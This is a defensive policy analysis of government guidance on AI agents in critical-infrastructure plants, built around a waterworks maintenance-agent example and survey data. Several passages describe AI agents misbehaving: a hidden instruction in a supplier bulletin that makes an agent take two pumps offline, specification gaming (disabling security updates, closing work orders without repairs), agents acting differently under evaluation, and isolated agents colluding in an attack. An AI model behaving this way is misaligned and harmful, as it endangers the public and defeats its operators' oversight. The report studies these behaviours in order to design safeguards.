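The purchasing scenario is a case of a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. The logs look normal because the agent did approve the payment. Investigators therefore need logs that record who or what prompted each action, as well as a separate identity for the agent.

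The pump downtime example is what ASD's ACSC and its partners call specification gaming, in which an agent meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In their own example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. No attacker is involved, and the agent's performance figures might look excellent.

### What the six agencies advise

The strictest advice is in the introduction, which tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value.

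Later passages are less strict. They explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents only did low-risk work. The conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks and links the need for caution to immature security practices, evaluation methods and standards. An infrastructure operator could therefore reasonably treat the restriction as an initial limit that may be relaxed later, but the agencies don't say what evidence would justify relaxing it.

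The main safeguards are:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry. Other systems refuse any agent that is not in the registry, and the agent gets credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them.
- The organisation introduces the agent in phases, expands its access and autonomy when evaluations support this, and reduces them after failures.
- By default, the agent stops in uncertain situations and refers the matter to a person.
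- The organisation classifies the agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and keeps earlier versions of the agent so that it can return to one that behaved well.
- A person approves high-impact actions in advance. The system's designers or the organisation using it decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in this.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Suppose one checking agent misses 10% of bad work orders. Adding a second, equally good agent would cut the share missed to 1% if the two made mistakes independently. But if both ran on the same LLM and read the same false data, they might miss the same orders, and the share would stay close to 10%.

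### Applying office advice to a plant

ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote the 2026 agent guidance partly for critical infrastructure, but they say it covers agents in "IT environments". They refer readers to the 2025 guidance for AI governance in OT. Neither document is binding, and the agencies don't explain how to combine the two for an agent that works in both IT and OT.

Two of the safeguards need changes before they suit physical equipment. Stopping and asking a person is a good default for an agent that handles invoices, but an agent that stopped while controlling a pump might leave the pump at the wrong speed. The agent's stop would have to trigger the kind of fallback the 2025 guidance recommends, in which the PLC returns to its fixed rules.

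Actions in operational technology are also harder to undo than those in an office, where staff can restore a deleted file from a backup. A waterworks cannot recall water dosed with too much of a chemical once it has reached people's taps. Many physical actions would therefore count as hard to reverse and need either advance approval or a limit that the agent cannot override.

The documents also differ on how much AI may do. The 2025 guidance accepts some active control by AI, while the 2026 agent guidance restricts agents to low-risk work. An infrastructure operator could sensibly use the 2026 document to decide what an agent may do, and the 2025 document to decide how to connect it to plant data, test it and replace it if it fails. Where the documents conflict, the operator could follow the stricter one.

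The FBI and the German and Dutch agencies helped write the 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology but not the 2026 document on AI agents. Neither document includes a reason, and the agencies' absence is not evidence that they disagree with the later one. Still, a German water company that looks to its national agency for advice will find the agency's name only on the 2025 guidance.

### A maintenance agent

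A maintenance agent is a useful test of the advice because it reads plant data but works in office software. Microsoft describes similar agents for manufacturers, which combine plant data, alarms, work orders and shift logs. They make recommendations and sometimes start a workflow step, with the right approvals.

Suppose the waterworks has three main pumps, each of which can supply 20 cubic metres an hour. The town uses 40, so two pumps have to be running. The agent might work like this:

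1. The plant sends hourly vibration summaries to a server in the DMZ. The agent reads them there with its own read-only login.
2. The bearing model predicts that pump 4 will fail within 21 days. The agent checks the stock of spare parts and drafts a work order.
3. The agent orders a bearing, which it may do without approval if the price is below £500.
4. The agent proposes doing the repair on Tuesday. The shift supervisor has someone measure the vibration, checks that the other two pumps are available and approves the date.
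5. A technician stops the pump and replaces the bearing.

The agent has no connection to the PLCs, so the one-way data flow is intact. But it can still cause a pump to stop, because a technician follows its work order.

Now suppose a supplier's bulletin contains a hidden instruction to schedule pump 5's repair for the same day. Both work orders look normal, and supervisors on different shifts approve one each. The remaining pump supplies only half of what the town uses, so the tank loses 20 cubic metres an hour. A full tank holds 400 cubic metres above its reserve, so it would fall to the reserve in 20 hours, but the repairs take a day.

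Human approval failed here because each supervisor saw only one order. A fixed rule in the scheduling software would work better if it blocked any order to take a second pump out of service, no matter who placed it. The rule has to be outside the agent, so that a hidden instruction to the agent cannot change it.

The waterworks could divide the agent's permissions like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Permission |
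|---|---|---|
| Draft a work order | Yes | The agent acts alone |
| Order a part | Usually, by returning it | The agent acts alone up to £500 |
| Close a work order without a repair | Yes, if someone notices in time | The maintenance planner approves |
| Take a pump out of service | Yes, but the town may lose pressure first | The shift supervisor approves, and the fixed rule applies |
| Change an alarm limit or pump setting | Perhaps not in time | The agent has no access |

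Closing a work order only changes a database, but it needs approval because an agent told to reduce overdue repairs could close the orders without anyone doing the repairs.

Dividing actions in this way also gives the supervisor time for proper checks. If the agent drafts 40 work orders a week and each one takes 20 minutes to review carefully, reviewing them all would take more than 13 hours. If only four of them take equipment out of service, reviewing those four would take 80 minutes.

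The waterworks could begin by letting the agent only draft work orders, then let it handle purchases too after a few months of good results. If the agent failed, the planner could go back to writing the work orders by hand.

### Agents in plants in 2026

Vendors are already putting agents closer to the physical process than the business levels where the 2025 guidance places them. In July, the automation company Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, to be launched in the autumn, with 28 more planned. The agents work inside Emerson's control platform, monitor the plant continuously and act only with human approval. One summarises the most important alarms during an alarm flood, and another looks for early signs of equipment failure.

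Emerson also plans to offer a tool for customers to build their own agents. A waterworks that used it would have to test an agent that no other plant had tried.

Honeywell allows its agents to do more. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform whose agents make "recommendations and automated decisions" on behalf of control-room operators. Honeywell demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In January, Borouge had announced the successful completion of a proof of concept there, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). Honeywell's announcement does not list the decisions that the agents made without approval.

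Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes a product that can act by itself, for example by replacing a sensor's readings with a calculated value if they drift. It runs on computers inside the plant, normally at level 3, and needs no internet connection. A small language model helps turn written procedures into automated instructions, but plant experts verify every response before control-room operators can use it. The model does not create new responses while the plant is running.

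This is a good defence against hallucinated procedures, but an agent can still choose a verified response in the wrong situation, much as the agent in the leaking-drum simulation gave a valid but harmful command. Replacing a sensor's readings with calculated values could also do harm if the sensor was right and the calculation was wrong, because the controller would act on a false value. A plant that allowed this would need an alert for every replacement and a safety cut-off with its own sensor.

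Honeywell also promotes the platform as a way to give each control-room operator more responsibilities and to help less experienced people run plants. That may ease a staff shortage, but it could also leave a plant with fewer people who can take over when the agents fail.

A refinery pilot of related Honeywell software gives some evidence of reliability, though this software only advised control-room operators. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes its use in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The software predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators acted on at least two of its alerts.

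Two other models in the pilot each reached about 75% accuracy. One predicted when heater tubes would need cleaning, and its results closely matched the operators' experience. The other predicted the level in the unit's drums, but TotalEnergies dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions the model did not include. An agent with authority to switch the drums would have lacked information about those conditions too.

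The evidence about these products comes from the vendors or from coverage of a Honeywell event. It includes no error rates for actions that agents took without approval.

### Do better models change the advice?

In 2025, CISA and its partners gave doubts about reliability as one reason for limiting AI. Models have improved considerably since then. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* recounts a forecast that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% at the start of 2025 to 87% in early 2026, and calls it largely accurate. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (October 2026) reports that AI agents also handled unfamiliar industrial systems in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen. That ability could be as useful to an attacker as to a maintenance agent.

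Small gains in reliability matter a lot for agents because errors accumulate over many steps. If a work order takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of orders without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it completes about 98%. For 2,000 orders a year, that means about 40 faulty orders instead of about 364.

The waterworks could reasonably let the better agent draft more orders and buy more parts. It could tolerate forty faulty orders if people check the ones that stop pumps, but not forty wrong chlorine doses.

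Kim's results with recent models suggest that high scores on general tests are also limited evidence of how an agent will perform at a particular plant. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, and that current evaluation methods only partly reflect real conditions. A record of the agent's work at the plant, checked against what technicians found, would be better evidence.

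Events in 2026 also gave infrastructure operators a reason for caution that has little to do with ordinary mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated in July, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

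The incident shows that capable agents can find ways around their restrictions, and better models may be better at this. But those agents were taking a hacking test, so the incident does not show how often a maintenance agent would misbehave. Limiting an agent's access reduces the harm from a mistake, an attack or unexpected behaviour, and the waterworks doesn't need to predict which will happen.

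In October, CISA, the NSA and a US Commerce Department centre issued voluntary advice on isolating advanced models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The advice is for AI companies, but two points are useful to infrastructure operators. The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model, which is a further reason not to depend on agents approving each other's work. They also advise using AI for simulated attacks only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. For the waterworks, that would mean a test rig with no connection to the live plant.

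Even small models helped keep the plant running in most of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated faults, and operators who bar agents from all control give up that benefit. As models improve, the best candidates for more autonomy are tasks in which fixed limits and a separate cut-off would contain the effects of a bad decision, as they do for the AI at ENEOS.

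## Can infrastructure operators do what the guidance asks?

Large utilities can probably follow most of the guidance, but many smaller organisations lack the equipment, records and staff it assumes. CISA and its partners tell operators to route AI connections through the "existing" DMZ or jump host, put AI recommendations through an existing change management process, and add AI failures to existing safety and incident plans, but many plants lack at least one of these.

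### What plants already have

The best readiness figures come from two SANS surveys of industrial security professionals. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) covers 330 people, and the 2026 survey covers 696. Security companies sponsored both, including Dragos, according to its *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025), and Claroty, according to its page for the *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). Dragos also summarises findings from its client work in *Launched*. *OT Security in 2026* (Kraus, 2026) gives figures for equipment inventories.

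| What the advice relies on | What organisations have | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A list of equipment | A fully automated OT inventory at 57% in Germany, 54% in the US and 33% elsewhere | Kraus |
| Separate plant and office networks | Poor separation in 81% of assessments | Dragos |
| Monitoring of the plant | Detection designed for OT at 49% | Christopher |
| An incident plan for OT | A dedicated plan at 57% | Christopher |
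| Practice | Annual tests of resilience plans at 29% | Zorz |
| Enough experienced staff | 68% say losing one or two veterans would delay their response or create severe risk | Zorz |

These figures probably make the industry look better prepared than it is. A town water utility with no security specialist is unlikely to answer a survey of security specialists or to hire Dragos for an assessment.

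Estimates of network monitoring vary most. In *OT Threat Landscape 2026*, Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have "meaningful" monitoring, but doesn't define the word or explain its method. In assessments of its own clients, it found adequate monitoring 46% of the time. Both figures could be right, since Dragos's clients are a small group that already pays for security. But Dragos sells monitoring, and the lower figure is best treated as a rough guess.

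A plant without monitoring will struggle to investigate an AI failure. In 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025, the first clue was someone noticing a problem with the process. Often nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attacker was involved. If AI had been running those processes, staff would also have had to consider model drift and a bad software update as possible causes, without that data.

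Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that half of the respondents to the 2025 SANS survey were investing in asset inventories and visibility, more than in any other technology. But only 13% said they could see every stage of an attack as it moved from office systems to plant equipment. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the same figure a year later.

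Budgets are growing at some companies. In a survey of 200 senior executives for the *2026 Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) from TXOne Networks, another security vendor, 88% said they had raised OT security spending by more than 10%. In the 2026 SANS survey, 43% still called budget the main barrier to better detection. Both results can be true, because a 10% rise on a £50,000 budget adds only £5,000.

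Staff shortages also give plants a reason to install AI. Muncaster reports that a third of organisations are using AI or automation to make up for possible shortages. The plants with the fewest people to supervise AI may therefore have the strongest reason to install it.

### A large utility and a small water system

Suppose an electricity company has 20,000 OT devices, a security team and a 24-hour control centre, while a town water system has 60 devices and two employees, like the department in Braham.

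The small system's one advantage is that it has fewer devices to inventory. If finding and recording each device takes 15 minutes, the two employees can finish in 15 hours. The electricity company would need 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year, so it has to buy software to do much of the work.

Monitoring, by contrast, is easier for the electricity company than for the water system. Keeping one person at a screen day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. The electricity company already has people on duty. The water system could pay an outside service to watch its network, but that would give another supplier access to its data.

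The two should therefore start in different places:

| Step | Electricity company | Water system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the AI already in use and add it to the inventory | Check whether fixed alarm limits would do the job without AI |
| 2 | Name a person to answer for each AI system | Ask suppliers what AI their products contain, and switch off what nobody needs |
| 3 | Put disclosure and an off switch into standard contracts | Forbid staff to upload network diagrams or PLC programs to public chatbots |
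| 4 | Build a test rig and a one-way data feed | Write down how to run the plant without AI, and practise it |
| 5 | Add AI logs to the existing monitoring | If AI still looks worthwhile, start with a model that only gives advice |

The water system's first four steps mostly take time, and they would help even if it never bought AI. Negotiating is harder, because a supplier that may rewrite a contract for a customer with 20,000 devices has little reason to do so for one with 60. Several small systems could ask for the same terms together.

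The gap between large and small organisations predates AI. Christopher (2025) writes in *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* that larger, regulated organisations are progressing quickly while smaller or less regulated ones remain behind.

### How far plants use AI

Some surveys measure the use of AI in industrial operations, and others measure its use in plant security. The two are easy to confuse, and neither kind of survey shows how many plants let AI control a process.

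| Use of AI | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Live industrial operations, all sectors | 61%, of which 20 points are mature and fully scaled | Cisco, over 1,000 decision-makers |
| Industrial operations at utilities, across several sites or fully scaled | 62% | Cisco, over 175 decision-makers |
| More than one OT security task | 7.9% | Takepoint Research |
| AI agents in production for OT security | 5.0% | Takepoint Research |
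| Direct control of a physical process | No figure | None |

RCR Wireless (2026) reports the results for all sectors, and Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) gives the figures for utilities. Cisco sells industrial networks and argues in its reports that AI needs better ones. Every company in the sample had annual revenue above $100 million, so the results cover large utilities such as electricity companies but not small-town water systems.

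The sample may also favour companies interested in AI. Of the utilities, 17% reported mature deployment, 45% broad deployment, 23% early deployment and 15% exploring or piloting, so all of them were at least exploring AI.

Cisco also uses "industrial operations" broadly, to include quality inspection, logistics, worker safety and predictive maintenance. A utility could therefore count as a broad adopter without letting AI change any set points. The result closest to process control is that 43% of utilities plan to use AI within five years to optimise energy distribution and balance loads.

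Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that AI is already moving into direct control. He describes early adopters that put AI into control loops and others exploring agents for solar farms, wind farms and mines, but he gives no numbers and names no plants. The ENEOS column and the products from Honeywell and Emerson show that such uses exist, but not how common they are.

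The 5.0% figure for AI agents comes from a Takepoint Research survey, first announced in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (22 July 2026). Another 16.2% of respondents were running a pilot or proof of concept. Nozomi, BlastWave and the news site Industrial Cyber sponsored the survey, and both Nozomi and BlastWave sell OT security products.

Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) covers agents "for any OT security function". An agent that sorts security alerts would count, but one that adjusts a distillation column would not. The survey therefore does not show that 5% of plants run on AI agents.

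The result is also imprecise. The announcement gives no sample size, and if 400 people answered, 5.0% would be only 20 of them. Respondents got early access to the findings, which may have attracted people already interested in the subject.

Only 11.9% of the survey's respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation, though some of the others may have had no AI to map. To follow the guidance, a plant that uses AI needs this information before it can decide where to require human approval or a fallback.

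### What supporters say

Published reactions were mostly favourable, and many came from security companies. The most practical argument came from Sam Maesschalck, an OT engineer at the training company Immersive Labs, who said the document gives engineers "something concrete to point to when they push back on unsafe or rushed adoption" (Dunn, 2025, *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*).

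The guidance could matter a lot inside a company. Lee writes that boards, executives and investors are pushing for AI, and that this pressure shortens testing and weakens scrutiny of new vendors. An engineer who wants six months of trials can now cite nine government agencies that recommend testing away from the live plant, although the agencies set no minimum length for the trials.

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, praises the guidance because it moves from theory to practice. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, she recommends that plants first find out where AI already interacts with their OT, then set up ways to check its output and talk to vendors about transparency. These steps are sensible for an organisation of any size.

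Some of the favourable coverage misstates the advice. Kelley describes AI in the guidance as an adviser, not a controller, but the agencies also allow limited active control. One sentence of her article omits a "not", which reverses the warning against LLMs making safety decisions, though she quotes the warning correctly later. Sivesind (2025), in *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*, writes that the document "mandates immediate action" and that it calls for a separate risk register for AI. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies advise adding AI to existing risk processes.

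### Four objections

No detailed critique by a named control engineer has become prominent. Maesschalck comes closest, although he supports the guidance. He warns that AI projects will fail if plants don't first fix older problems, such as missing equipment inventories and devices that cannot supply enough data.

**The guidance assumes groundwork that many plants lack.** The survey results support this objection. A one-way data feed adds little protection if the office network already has an open route to the controllers, and a plant cannot add AI to its incident plan if it doesn't have one. CISA and its partners refer readers to general OT security advice. They also tell infrastructure operators to consider their current capacity to maintain AI, so a poorly prepared operator could reasonably decide to wait. But the agencies never say which basics must be in place first. A short list would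 have made it easier for a small utility to put off adopting AI.

The guidance sets few measurable thresholds. The only performance targets are in the fictional generator example. Plants differ too much to share process limits, but the agencies could have suggested ranges for how often to test a fallback or how long to keep logs. Without such ranges, two auditors could disagree about whether the same plant follows the advice.

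The guidance largely does not rank its measures. The agencies call some things "vital" or "essential", single out certain kinds of data for protection, and put the business case before the technical work. But an infrastructure operator with time for only three measures would have to choose them without the guidance's help. Shorter lists exist for OT security in general, such as Dragos's five priorities: incident response, network separation, monitoring, control of remote access and repair of the riskiest vulnerabilities. A similar list for AI would have helped small operators.

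The criticism that the guidance leaves cost aside is only partly fair. The agencies include cost in the business case, but they give no estimates and no cheaper version of the measures. Dunn separately says the document does not address long-standing concerns about underfunded OT security, though technical advice cannot supply that money. In November, the OT Cyber Coalition took the matter to Congress and the US administration with 18 recommendations that drew on four roundtables. According to The IT Nerd, they include better funding for infrastructure operators with few resources.

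### Who contributed, and what they sell

CISA and its partners thank BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and unnamed Australian critical infrastructure organisations for contributing. BP is the only named contributor that mainly runs industrial plants. The other five sell networking or security products, and some sell the kind of monitoring the agencies recommend.

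Nozomi Networks offers network visibility, threat detection and AI-powered analysis, and Palo Alto Networks promotes its own platform for OT security. Marcus Fowler, who heads Darktrace's US government business, told Sivesind that the guidance's focus on behavioural analytics and anomaly detection was encouraging. Darktrace would probably benefit if more plants followed that advice.

The contributors therefore had a commercial interest and a chance to influence the text. That does not prove they changed it, and the agencies do not say who suggested which passage. The agencies state that they endorse no company or product. Their monitoring example uses statistical process control, which a plant can do in a spreadsheet. Other advice could reduce sales, such as the suggestion to consider established technology before AI.

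Plants have some independent reason to want monitoring, since they need records to investigate failures. Vendors' estimates of the benefit deserve more caution. Lee reports that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Those organisations may also have had larger teams and better backups, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference. Dragos also sells monitoring, though it is not among the named contributors.

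Buying an AI-based monitoring product would also make the rest of the advice apply, because even AI that only looks for attackers makes the plant's network an "AI-enabled OT system". The buyer should therefore list the product in the AI inventory, ask the vendor where the plant's data goes, and plan what to do if the product fails.

Contributors to the guidance may not agree with everything in it. Cisco, one of the contributors, tells utilities that expanding AI requires a shift away from "human-in-the-loop workflows" to decisions made between machines. This conflicts with the agencies' caution about active control. A contributor's products or sales advice may therefore not follow the guidance.

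### Has anyone used it?

A year after publication, there appears to be no public account of a utility applying the guidance or a regulator adopting it. The clearest sign of uptake is a summary that WaterISAC, which shares security information with water utilities, sent its members on 4 December 2025, a day after the guidance was published. *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) urged organisations that plan to use AI to integrate it without adding operational risk. The summary shows that water utilities could have known about the advice, but not that any of them changed a contract, test or control.

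Vendors have mostly welcomed or summarised the document. None of the statements above describes a product that a vendor redesigned because of it.

Some operators may be using the guidance despite the lack of public examples. Utilities rarely publish details of their defences, and an engineer who used the document to stop a bad purchase would leave no public trace. The Takepoint Research questionnaire covers whether organisations are preparing for AI rules and frameworks, but does not name this guidance. In a future survey, researchers could ask whether people have read it and what they did differently.

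Experience with earlier requirements suggests that publishing the guidance may not achieve much on its own. In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that most federal civilian agencies had not carried out 2023 requirements for OT and other connected devices, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). The White House budget office had imposed those requirements, whereas a water company is free to ignore the AI guidance.

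The OT Cyber Coalition wants CISA to issue a binding directive on OT security for federal agencies. Michael Garcia, its policy director, told Starks that this would make the government take "its own medicine" and show private companies what to ask of their suppliers. The proposal concerns OT security as a whole, not AI in particular.

Some evidence suggests that binding rules help. In the 2025 SANS survey, regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts, according to Christopher. Regulated sites may also be larger and better funded, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. A new rule without money or outside help could simply add paperwork for a two-person water department that already cannot finish its work.
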